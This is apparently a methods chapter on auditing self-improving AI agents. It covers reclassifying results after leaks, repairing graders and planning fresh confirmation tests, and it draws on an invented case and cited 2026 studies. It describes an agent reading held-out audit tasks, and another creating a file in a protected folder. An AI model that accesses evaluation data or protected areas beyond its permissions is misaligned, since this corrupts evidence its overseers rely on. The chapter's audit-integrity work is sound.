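Rerunning an exposed test with new random seeds supports a narrower claim than a new test would. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) studied how small code models recover after failing a task. An exploratory run had suggested that a model does better starting from scratch than seeing its own failed program. İşcan repeated the comparison with new outputs on the same 290 combinations of task and model. In both runs, models solved 18 more combinations when starting from scratch than when shown their failed program.

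This confirms that the effect wasn't a lucky draw of outputs, but it doesn't show that the effect holds on other tasks, and İşcan doesn't claim that it does. Repeating the test on the original 290 combinations couldn't show that, however many times it was run. On 60 combinations outside the original sample, the net advantage was 1, compared with about 4 expected at the same rate, but 60 combinations are too few to show that the effect is weaker elsewhere.

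### A decision table

Reclassification needs a third label, "invalid", besides confirmatory and exploratory. A result is invalid if its score doesn't measure what the team says it measures, so that it can't even suggest a claim. The table below is inferred from Lonkar's conditions for a confirmatory audit and from the cases in this section. It assumes the audit was otherwise sound.

| What happened | Status of the result | Reason |
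|---|---|---|
| Someone saw the score after the freeze, and nothing changed | Confirmatory | The score came too late to affect the candidate, the claim or the analysis |
| Someone saw the score, and the search continued | Confirmatory for the version already frozen, exploratory for later versions | The score could have shaped every later version |
| The agent or an engineer read audit tasks before the freeze | Exploratory for every version that could have inherited the information, and invalid on tasks whose answers it copied | Other tasks might have led to a different candidate |
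| Logs are missing | Exploratory, unless other records show that the audit stayed closed | The team can't show that it isolated the audit |
| The team repaired the grader after seeing scores | Exploratory under the new grader. The original result stays confirmatory if the fault was too small to change the conclusion, and is invalid if it was not | What the team saw in the audit prompted the new scoring rule |
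| A breach reached only one of several runs | Exploratory for that run, confirmatory for runs that inherited nothing from it | Information can spread only where there is a route |

The first row also covers an interruption in which nobody learns anything about performance. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how small drones move, includes examples of this and the opposite case. Its first experiment showed a large gap between contaminated and safe data, but an audit found that the two conditions weren't comparable. The researchers had already inspected those results, so they treated them as exploratory and excluded them from their inference, then fixed a new plan with new random seeds.

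During the second experiment, the researchers timed one partial run and then changed how the software stored its data. They had not looked at any scientific results, and they restarted every seed, so the change gave them no opportunity to favor a conclusion.

When logs are missing, the team can restore the original label if it later finds records that cover the gap, such as a backup of the access log. An argument that a leak was unlikely is not enough to restore it.

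Grader repairs are the hardest cases because the corrected score is often more accurate. In the earlier example, where the grader rejected correct patches over a blank line, the 3-point gain stays the planned result and the 5-point gain is exploratory.

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes a study of AI code review in which the original hand scoring had counted claims in four runs whose answers were empty. Kwon rebuilt the scorer and remeasured every number in the study, not just those from the four runs.

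Kwon's study also shows that a result can turn out to be unsupported without any leak. The study compared ways of reviewing code on eight cases, with three repetitions of each. Two comparisons looked significant when Kwon treated the repetitions as independent (p = 0.017 and 0.019). When Kwon used the case as the unit of analysis, the p-values rose to 0.0625 and 0.109, and Kwon stopped claiming a difference. Before a team blames a disappointing reanalysis on a breach, it should check whether the original analysis was sound.

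When a breach affects one of several runs, the team's remaining claims depend on how many clean runs are left. Chen and colleagues require at least two independent, audited reruns of the full loop to claim that an improvement is repeatable. A team that loses one of five runs can still make that claim, but a team that loses one of two can't, though its clean run still supports a claim about the system it produced. The team should exclude the exposed run based on the access record, not the run's score, and publish the averages with and without it.

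### Applying the table to the breach at checkpoint 7

In the invented case, the agent opened 30 task files from A while building checkpoint 7, and the team later chose checkpoint 14, which descends from checkpoint 7. The following labels apply to any scores on A.

| Checkpoints | Status on A | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Clean | The loop saved them before anyone could have read A |
| 7, 8, 11, 14, 15, 19 | Exploratory | Checkpoint 7 read the tasks, and the others inherited its code and memory |
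| 13, 18 | Exploratory | Both contain a search tool copied from the exposed line |
| 9, 10, 12, 16, 17, 20 | Exploratory by default | The loop overwrote a shared notes file that may have carried the information |

Checkpoint 14's score of 62% is therefore exploratory, and so is its advantage over the starting version. Suppose the starting version solved 236 tasks and checkpoint 14 solved 248. The agent had read 30 tasks, so the leak could account for the entire gain of 12. If checkpoint 14 solved all 30 only because of the leak, it would have solved 218 without it, fewer than the starting version. This assumption is extreme, but nothing in the records rules it out.

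The result is still partly valid. The grader worked, and checkpoint 14 also scored highest on the selection partition, so the checkpoint may well be better. But success on any task where it reproduces an answer from A isn't evidence of skill at fixing bugs.

The planned curve also loses most of its value, because only one of its four checkpoints, checkpoint 5, predates the breach. The team can compare checkpoint 5 with the starting version, but can no longer use A to show that gains kept accumulating after checkpoint 5.

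Under the scoped rule, the team could also test checkpoint 6 on A, because that checkpoint is clean. It would first write down a new rule, "test the last checkpoint saved before the breach", which depends on the access log and not on the content of the tasks. However, the team has already seen how related versions did on A, and it might not have tested checkpoint 6 if those scores had been poor. The result would be stronger evidence than checkpoint 14's score, but weaker than a result from an unchanged plan. To confirm either checkpoint's result properly, the team needs tasks that have played no part in the work so far.

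### How three studies reclassified their results

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent from one company checks research by an agent from another. To test such checkers, Dong and Chen planted 43 defects in 20 of 30 synthetic research records and published a hash of the answer key when they registered the trial. An agent from a second company then audited their files and found that the key itself had been public since registration. A rule meant to keep the key out of the shared repository pointed to the wrong place. Anyone could also have regenerated the key from the public code.

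Dong and Chen gave each record to a model with no memory of the others, and they report no sign that any model read the key. But they can't prove from their records that none did, so they withdrew the claim of blinding and labeled every figure exploratory.

The same audit also found a fault in the scoring. One group of models found 38 of the 43 defects under the frozen scoring rules. Its score rose to 43 of 43 when Dong and Chen expanded those rules after the outputs already existed. They now treat 38 as the reportable score and 43 as exploratory. Neither score can count as confirmation, because the blinding was lost.

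The trial was still useful. A model from the other company blocked all 30 records, including the ten with no planted defect, mainly because it read one rule more literally and required a source for every number. Dong and Chen changed their rulebook to make such rules easier to decide.

İşcan's study failed one of its integrity checks, an automatic search for outputs copied from the earlier exploratory run. The search flagged 34 of 7,000 records, which made the whole run an "audit failure" under the frozen rules. İşcan investigated before changing any code. The flagged outputs came from different random seeds, but some prompts were identical by design, so a small model could easily write the same short program twice.

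İşcan then amended the check so that matching outputs no longer caused a failure, but a copied seed still did. The run passed the amended check, and İşcan reports both verdicts side by side. A later part of the study failed because the checking program had looked for 120 baseline results in the wrong collection. İşcan handled this the same way and didn't change any outputs or scores in either case.

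The explanation is convincing, but any researcher whose study fails a check would want to find one. İşcan accepts that a dated amendment carries less weight than an unamended plan. Publishing the original verdict lets readers who reject the explanation use the stricter result.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) has a more conservative rule, which let reviewers make a result inconclusive but not turn a failure into a pass. The researchers dated and committed five amendments before collecting the data each one affected. Four later appendices corrected the reporting and added a descriptive bound, but left every run, rule and main quantity unchanged. The reviewers' rule is safer for a sealed audit, because a review that can only lower a result's status gives nobody a reason to search for excuses. However, the team can lose a sound result to a false alarm.

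Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) reclassified an entire study in *Auditing the Audit*. They tested two language models on five safety benchmarks, making ten combinations, to check whether scores respond to changes in meaning and not just in wording. After registering their plan, they found faults in their scoring programs and classed every later analysis as exploratory. They then sorted the ten combinations by how far each had got through a list of six checks.

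| Category | Combinations |
|---|---|
| The test did not suit the benchmark | 3 |
| Nobody had validated the scorer | 3 |
| Failed a numerical check | 2 |
| Exploratory | 2 |
| Confirmatory | 0 |

None of the ten combinations could count as confirmatory, because that required passing all six checks and two of the checks existed only as proposals. The two exploratory combinations had passed every check in operation, with results clearly above the threshold. It would therefore be misleading to present "none of ten confirmed" as a finding about the benchmarks, and Li and colleagues warn against that reading.

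Their experience is a strong reason to be cautious about repaired graders. They introduced one of the scoring faults while fixing another. The new program looked for two words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and fell back on the most common answer. The numbers looked plausible, and the researchers noticed the fault only when they inspected the underlying probabilities. Together, the repairs changed seven of the ten verdicts.

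### Precedents in medicine and physics

Clinical trials often conceal which treatment each patient receives, and doctors sometimes have to break that concealment in an emergency. SPIRIT, a guideline for writing trial protocols, includes sample wording for this. Under this wording, the investigator must report every break and the reason for it, and must not reveal the treatment to the patient, the sponsor or other staff. The wording also specifies that breaking the concealment is not necessarily a reason to stop the drug.

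In an AI audit, it also makes sense to decide whether to use a system separately from what to claim about it. A team should report every breach, even one that probably did no harm, and limit who else learns what was exposed. But it doesn't have to stop using checkpoint 14 just because the checkpoint's score is no longer confirmatory.

Clinical trial teams also plan for breaches in advance. *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025), from the industry groups ACRO and TransCelerate, notes that the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), includes possible unblinding in a blinded trial's risk assessment. The paper identifies a familiar weak point in the software that manages treatment assignments, whose reports reach the wrong people through careless access settings or email. An audit team could make a similar list before the run and agree on how it would classify a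 result after each kind of breach.

The comparison with a clinical trial is limited because one exposed task in a self-improvement loop can affect every later version of the system. Breaking the code for a single patient may do little damage to the rest of a trial, since patients don't inherit anything from one another.

Particle physicists use a related method called blind analysis. They may add a secret offset to a measured value, or hide the data where a signal would appear, until they have settled the analysis. They can still correct a mistake they find after removing the blind, but they need to tell readers that the correction came afterward. If a grader is repaired after the results are known, the audit report should disclose that too.

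### A model disclosure statement

Li and colleagues propose recording eight things about each fault:

1. an identifier and the type of fault
2. when and how someone discovered it
3. the results it affected
4. what readers would have seen in the reported numbers
5. whether the fault was there from the start or came in during a repair
6. the fix, with a test that would catch the same fault again
7. how much the main result changed
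8. what remains unfixed

They consider a record useless for auditing if it leaves out the fourth or seventh item, because readers then can't tell what the wrong number was or how much it changed.

A report of a leak also needs to give the period of exposure, the lineage and the new status of each claim. It also helps to date each change to the analysis. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* separates choices in the original plan, changes made before the researchers saw any outcomes, and changes made afterward. The following statement applies these practices to the invented case.

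> On [date] we reported that checkpoint 14 solved 248 of the 400 tasks in partition A (62%), against 236 (59%) for the starting version. Because the agent had access to audit tasks (breach 1), we now classify this comparison as exploratory and withdraw it as confirmation of an improvement. A storage update at 14:10 on [date] let the agent's account read the folder that holds A, and at 15:25, while building checkpoint 7, the agent opened 30 task files. A second update closed the folder before work on checkpoint 8 began. The auditor found the reads in the access log on [date], after we had received the scores. Checkpoints 1 to 6 predate the exposure. Checkpoints 8, 11, 14, 15 and 19 descend from checkpoint 7, and checkpoints 13 and 18 contain a tool copied from that line. We can't clear checkpoints 9, 10, 12, 16, 17 and 20, because the loop overwrote a shared notes file and we kept no copies.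 We don't know how much the leak raised the score. If we count all 30 exposed tasks as failures for checkpoint 14 only, its score falls to 54.5%. The true effect could be larger, because the agent may have learned something that helped on other tasks. Checkpoint 14 contains a rule for a file format that occurs in only one repository in A. We have retired A for checkpoints 7 to 20, for their descendants, and for any system whose developers have seen these results. We did not change the grader or the analysis after seeing the scores. Before each round, the loop now checks whether the agent's account can open the audit folders, and stops if it can or if the check fails to run. We will keep copies of the shared notes in future runs, but we can't recover the missing ones. The access log shows no reads of partition B.

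## Running a fresh confirmation

After the breach, the coding agent's team has an exploratory result for checkpoint 14 and 400 unopened tasks in B. The team can use B to test the checkpoint properly, but nobody can reseal B once it is open, so everything else has to be settled first. No published source gives a full procedure for this, so the steps below combine rules that several 2026 studies set for their own one-time tests with inference from the statistics.

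1. Repair the isolation. The team closes the route that exposed A and confirms that the agent's account can't open B. Otherwise B may leak in the same way.
2. Choose one candidate, using any data except B.
3. Freeze the candidate and the version it will be compared with, and hash both.
4. Write down the claim, the pass rule and what each possible outcome will mean.
5. Verify that nobody has accessed B.
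6. Run both versions on B once.
7. Report the result, whatever it is.

### Choosing the candidate

The team may use both A and the selection partition to choose a checkpoint, because A is now ordinary development material. The simplest choice is checkpoint 14, unchanged. It contains a special rule for a repository in A, but B shares no repositories with A, so the rule shouldn't raise the checkpoint's score on B. If the agent learned something from A that also helps on B, the gain on B is still real. That gain supports a claim about the checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the loop would have found the improvement without the leak. To show that, the team would have to restart the loop from checkpoint 6 and test the result.

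Testing several candidates on B and reporting the best would bring back the selection effect. *Third Eye* (2026), a study of successive model updates, measured this effect in a small diagnostic with eight parent models. Using the same scores to pick the best of three candidates and to report its result overstated that result by 2.09 percentage points. A team that can't decide between two checkpoints could test both, each at the 2.5% significance level instead of 5%.

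### Committing to the plan

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* sets out strict rules for such a plan in its Discovery Certification Protocol (DCP). DCP tests whether a research agent's result is useful and whether it depended on the agent's own experiments. Before the agent starts, researchers register the selection and stopping rules, along with the task, model, tools, budgets, baseline and statistical analysis. The selection rule then fixes the final output before anyone sees its final score. Researchers keep a record of every attempt that starts, including timeouts and invalid outputs.

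DCP also sets an error budget, which is the total chance of a false positive that the researchers accept. Every confirmatory audit that starts uses up its share, even if the result is incomplete or "recovered". A result is recovered if a fresh agent reaches the same score from the same starting information, without the first agent's experimental results. In two of the audits, the researchers divided a total of 5% among seven checks, giving four of them 0.5% each and three 1% each.

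This rule prevents a team from getting extra chances to pass by looking for breaches only after disappointing scores and then voiding those audits. In the invented case, the auditor found the breach after the team had received its scores on A. If the plan had divided 5% equally between A and B, the team would test B at 2.5% and could not reuse A's share. If the plan gave B no share, the team could reasonably test B at 5%, but it should report B as its second audit.

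*Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias* (Pan, 2026) shows how to use exposed data to plan a test and then run it on untouched data. Pan studied neural networks that split particle-collision data into two channels, one that should separate signal from background and one that should hold only disturbances such as detector effects. A network counts as cleaner if its disturbance channel reveals less about the signal. Pan asked whether cleaner networks also give less biased measurements of the signal's strength.

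Two shards (portions of the data) had already influenced the analysis. Across them, cleanliness and bias were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.036), and three of six clear improvements in cleanliness did not reduce the bias. Pan used these results only to plan a test on a third shard.

Before opening that shard, Pan fixed the comparison, the random seeds, the analysis settings and the decision rule, and recorded the size and checksum of all six files. A check confirmed that the system held no raw or cached copies of them. Pan then opened the shard once and allowed no further tuning. The plan compared three pairs of networks and set three conditions for confirmation:

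- at least two pairs had to show a clear improvement in cleanliness
- every pair had to keep its ability to separate signal from background
- in at least a third of the clearly improved pairs, the bias had to stay the same or rise

Cleanliness improved greatly in all three pairs, with almost no loss of separation. The bias rose in two pairs and fell in one, so the test confirmed that a cleaner network doesn't reliably give a less biased measurement.

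The decision rule was lenient, because one contrary pair out of three would have satisfied it. Even if cleaner networks had lower bias 90% of the time, about 27% of such tests would produce at least one contrary pair. Only about 3% would produce two or more, so the actual result is stronger evidence than the rule required. Pan doesn't present the thresholds as significance tests and limits the conclusion to this one setup.

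Pan's check for local copies can't rule out that someone had seen the files elsewhere, since they are public. The coding agent's auditor can do better by reading the access log for B from the day of the draw, checking the backups and search indexes, and comparing B with its published commitment. The auditor should do this before the run, because a team that has just seen a good score will be tempted to overlook a gap in the log.

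### Finding fresh tasks

A reserve such as B is usually the best source, because the auditor drew it from the same pool as A. Its weaknesses are its fixed size and its age. If A's tasks were in the underlying model's original training data, B's may have been too.

Newly written tasks avoid the problem of age, and the team can order as many as it needs. But they may be easier or harder than the old ones, or reflect the writers' habits. The writers shouldn't know how the candidate failed on A, because they might then write tasks that suit the candidate.

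Tasks that arise after the freeze, such as newly reported bugs, can't have influenced the candidate. However, the kinds of bugs may have changed. Somebody may also have published the fixes before the test runs, so the agents must not be able to look them up. The bugs must come from repositories new to the loop, since the team's claim is about such repositories.

*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much the source of the tasks matters. Four AI agents spent 104 hours training a small language model to do well on six development tests. Each test was paired with a held-out test that measured the same ability with different material. The table shows the scores of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a finished model that the agents did not train.

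| Ability | How the held-out tasks differ | Development score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Other half of the same benchmark | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| Mathematics | Contests from November 2025 on, instead of early 2025 | 42.9 | 42.2 |
| Code | Problems from 2025, instead of 2024 | 43.9 | 31.4 |
| Multi-step action | Other types of household task | 82.4 | 65.9 |
| Knowledge | A different benchmark | 63.8 | 36.4 |
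| Instruction following | A different benchmark | 84.9 | 31.1 |

The two halves of the logic benchmark, which resemble A and B, gave almost the same score. Newer tasks made little difference to the mathematics score but lowered the code score by 12.5 points, and a different benchmark lowered the instruction-following score by 53.8 points. The model was the same throughout, so the change of tasks caused these drops. Some of the drop in code could be because the model had seen the older problems in training.

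### Running both versions

The team has to run both the candidate and the starting version on the fresh tasks, with the same budget, time limits and underlying model. If the team ran only the candidate, checkpoint 14, and it solved 50% of the new set, nobody could tell whether the leak had inflated its 62% on A or the new tasks were harder. Nobody could tell from the starting version's old score on A either.

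A smaller gain on held-out tests can be mistaken for overfitting. In *Athanor*, the model that the agents trained beat its base model by 50.0 points on the development tests and 38.0 on the held-out tests. The finished model's lead over the same base model also shrank, from 50.3 to 39.3 points, though the agents' search had no influence on that model. Most of the shrinkage therefore seems to come from differences between the two sets of tasks.

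A comparison on the same tasks still needs tasks of suitable difficulty, because the team learns nothing from a task that both versions always fail. The team also shouldn't discard the tasks that the starting version solved. Some of those successes were lucky, and removing those tasks would give the candidate an unfair advantage.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison in a loop where a language-model agent edits its own weights between periods of work on simulated household tasks. In each editing session, which the researchers call a night, the agent may request one confirmation on 256 reserved tasks that it can't use in its own experiments. The edited and unedited versions attempt the same tasks with the same random seeds.

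### Calculating the number of tasks

In a paired comparison, a task counts as +1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the starting version does, and 0 if they get the same result. If the versions disagree on a share $d$ of tasks and the true gain is $\Delta$, the variance of these values is $d-\Delta^2$. To show that the gain is above zero, the team needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,(d-\Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

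independent tasks. The value of $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing if the gain is real. The table assumes that the versions disagree on 20% of tasks. The columns for related tasks use the design effect of 1.3 from the coding agent's protocol.

| True gain | Independent tasks needed | Related tasks needed | Power of B's 400 tasks, if independent | Power of B's 400 tasks, if related |
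|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,370 | 1,780 | 38% | 32% |
| 5 points | 490 | 635 | 73% | 63% |
| 8 points | 190 | 240 | 98% | 94% |

If the test on B has only 2.5% of the error budget, detecting a 5-point gain requires about 620 independent tasks, and the test's power falls from 73% to 61%.

The rate of disagreement also matters, and it may well be above 20%. In Fan and colleagues' final test, the edited agent alone succeeded in 15.5% of paired attempts and the unedited agent alone in 11.9%. The two agents therefore disagreed in 27.4% of attempts, with a net gain of 3.6 points. At that rate of disagreement, confirming a 5-point gain would take about 670 independent tasks. The coding agent's team can estimate its own rate on the selection partition.

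Some teams use far smaller tests. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes held-out sets for improving agents, most with four to eight cases, and acknowledges that these reveal little beyond gross failure. The paper does defend a claim of generalization for its largest set, where the score on 19 cases rose by 10.5 points, but that is a net gain of only two cases. Even if the two versions differed only on those two cases, the new version would win both by chance a quarter of the time.

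The calculation is for a gain above zero, but the coding agent's protocol requires the lower bound on the gain to be at least 3 points. For a required margin $\delta$, the denominator becomes $(\Delta-\delta)^2$. If the true gain is 5 points, the team would need about 3,050 independent tasks, and the chance of passing on B would be only about 20%. The team could collect more tasks, or make the weaker claim that checkpoint 14 solves more tasks than the starting version. The weaker claim is legitimate if the team adopts it before opening B and discloses that the original plan required a 3-point margin. Checkpoint 14 would then need a net gain of about 17 tasks to pass.

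Lonkar's planning condition for Evidence-Governed Evolution is much more conservative:

$$n \ge \frac{8\ln(1/e)}{\lambda^2 g^2}, \qquad m \ge \frac{32\ln(1/c)}{(1-\lambda)^2 g^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of audit tasks, and $m$ is the number of separate tasks on which the team checks its grader against a more trusted procedure. The gap $g$ is the distance between the true gain and the pass threshold. The permitted errors for the two samples are $e$ and $c$, and $\lambda$ divides the gap between them. For audit number $j$ with $R$ metrics and a total error budget $\alpha$, both error levels are

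$$e = c = \frac{3\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2 R}$$

The second audit therefore gets a quarter of the error allowed for the first.

With three metrics, a 5% budget, a gap of 10 points and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first audit requires 16,913 audit tasks and 67,651 grader checks for each metric. The tenth audit requires 158,247 observations in total. Halving the gap to 5 points would quadruple all these figures.

Grader checks and the shrinking error levels account for much of this requirement, but not all of it. Suppose executable tests define success, so the grader needs no checking, and the team plans a single statistical test at the 5% level. For a 95% chance of confirming a 5-point gain, Lonkar's approach still requires about 9,600 tasks, while the formula for paired comparisons gives about 860. Lonkar's bound assumes only that scores stay within a fixed range, so it doesn't take into account that the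 two versions usually agree. Lonkar describes the condition as sufficient but not necessary, and notes that methods using the observed variance can be tighter. A team planning one comparison on pass-or-fail tasks can reasonably use the smaller figure.

### Why the confirmed gain is usually smaller

A candidate chosen for its high score probably had some good luck, which won't carry over to fresh tasks. The agents in *Athanor* noticed this in their own records and re-evaluated 23 of their best candidates with new random seeds. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average drop was only 0.4 points, and the largest was 1.1. But these repeats used the same tasks, so they removed only the luck in the model's answers. On fresh tasks, a candidate also loses any advantage it had from the particular tasks in the old set.

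Larger drops can occur when researchers repeat the whole loop. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a detector of AI-altered medical scans that improves itself by writing notes and image-analysis tools. The best of its 49 configurations scored 87.0% on a set of 200 images, but two more runs with different learning images scored 76.5% and 74.5%. The three runs averaged 79.3%, no better than the 79.5% the detector scored without self-improvement. Another configuration dropped less when repeated, from 86.5% to 81.5%. Chen and Feng conclude that the best single runs often fail to replicate, although they repeated only these two configurations.

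On 2,000 fresh images, Chen and Feng report 85.4% for the configuration that had scored 87.0%, compared with 76.5% for the original detector, so the earlier result was not just luck with the test images. The first run had apparently produced a better detector, but the loop did not do so reliably. This is why Chen and colleagues treat the quality of the final system and the repeatability of the loop as separate claims. A test of checkpoint 14 on B can support only the claim about the final system's quality, however many times the team runs the frozen checkpoint with new seeds.

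The fresh images also replaced contaminated evidence. Chen and Feng found that 145 of the 200 images in one of their test sets came from the training pool. They now treat a separate evaluation of 2,000 clean and 2,000 distorted images as definitive, after confirming with a program that it shared no images with the training data or the earlier test sets. The larger sample narrowed the 95% interval from about ±5 points to ±1.6.

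If researchers report every result, they have no general reason to expect a gain measured on fresh tasks to shrink again. In the one session when Fan and colleagues' agent kept an edit, the edit reduced wasted steps by 6.3 points on the reserved tasks and by 6.4 on the final held-out tasks. But if teams publish only the tests that pass, the published gains will be too high. If the true gain is 5 points and the tasks are related, the tests on B that pass would show an average gain of about 6.5 points.

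### What the team may claim

The team should define the possible outcomes before opening B. The limits below assume the weaker claim, a 5% significance level, 20% disagreement, and a design effect of 1.3. They also assume that a gain under 3 points is too small to matter.

| Outcome | Result on B | What the team may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Net gain of 17 tasks or more | Checkpoint 14 solves more tasks than the starting version, on tasks like those in B |
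| Inconclusive | Between a net loss of 4 and a net gain of 16 | The test did not show an improvement, and did not rule out a useful one |
| Failure | Net loss of 5 tasks or more | A gain of 3 points or more is unlikely |
| Second breach before the freeze | Any | The result is exploratory |
| No fresh tasks left | None | Only the exploratory result on A |

Even after a pass, the team can't claim that gains accumulated during the run. It could test that claim on B by running the planned earlier checkpoints after the main comparison, since all of them were frozen before anyone opened B. The plan has to include these extra runs, and the report has to say that the leak may have contributed to any gains after checkpoint 6.

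An inconclusive result is quite likely with only 400 tasks. If checkpoint 14 were no better than the starting version, the test would be inconclusive about 63% of the time, fail 32% of the time and wrongly pass 5% of the time. After an inconclusive result, the starting version would stay in place for now, but a larger test might still succeed. The team can't add the scores from A to reach the threshold, because those scores are exploratory. If the team expects to need more tasks, it could plan two tests from the start, each at the 2.5% level.

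After a failure, the team shouldn't search the other 19 checkpoints for one that passes on B. Fan and colleagues' agent accepted such a failure in its fourth session, withdrawing an edit that had looked good in practice tests but brought no improvement on the reserved tasks.

But that reserve may not have been completely fresh. The researchers set aside 300 tasks, and two sessions each ran a confirmation on 256 reserved tasks. If both sessions drew from the same 300, they shared at least 212 tasks. Any overlap did little harm, since the second edit failed and the main result comes from other tasks, but a pass would have been weaker evidence.

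If someone discovers a second breach, the team applies the same rules as after the first, so the result for checkpoint 14 stands only if the team can show that the access came after the freeze. Whether or not the result stands, the audit has used its share of the error budget. After two breaches, it makes sense to have an outside organization hold the next partition.

DCP's records include a precedent for handling problems during the test itself. In an audit that used data about beans, one agent created an extra file in a protected folder, which made the audit incomplete under the original rules. The researchers later decided that such a file was harmless and changed the rule, and the result then passed. Because they had already seen some of the scores, they labeled the revised result exploratory and published both verdicts. DCP also distinguishes incomplete audits, which need a sound rerun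 on fresh tasks, from audits that are inconclusive because of statistical uncertainty, which need more tasks.

A team with no reserve left can still write new tasks or wait for new bugs to appear. It can't make a fresh partition by reshuffling A and B. Methods for repeated queries don't help either, because their guarantees don't cover tasks that have already leaked by another route. Waiting does little harm if the team can keep running the frozen checkpoint, but a provider may withdraw the underlying model, so the team should find out how long the model will remain available before deciding to wait.
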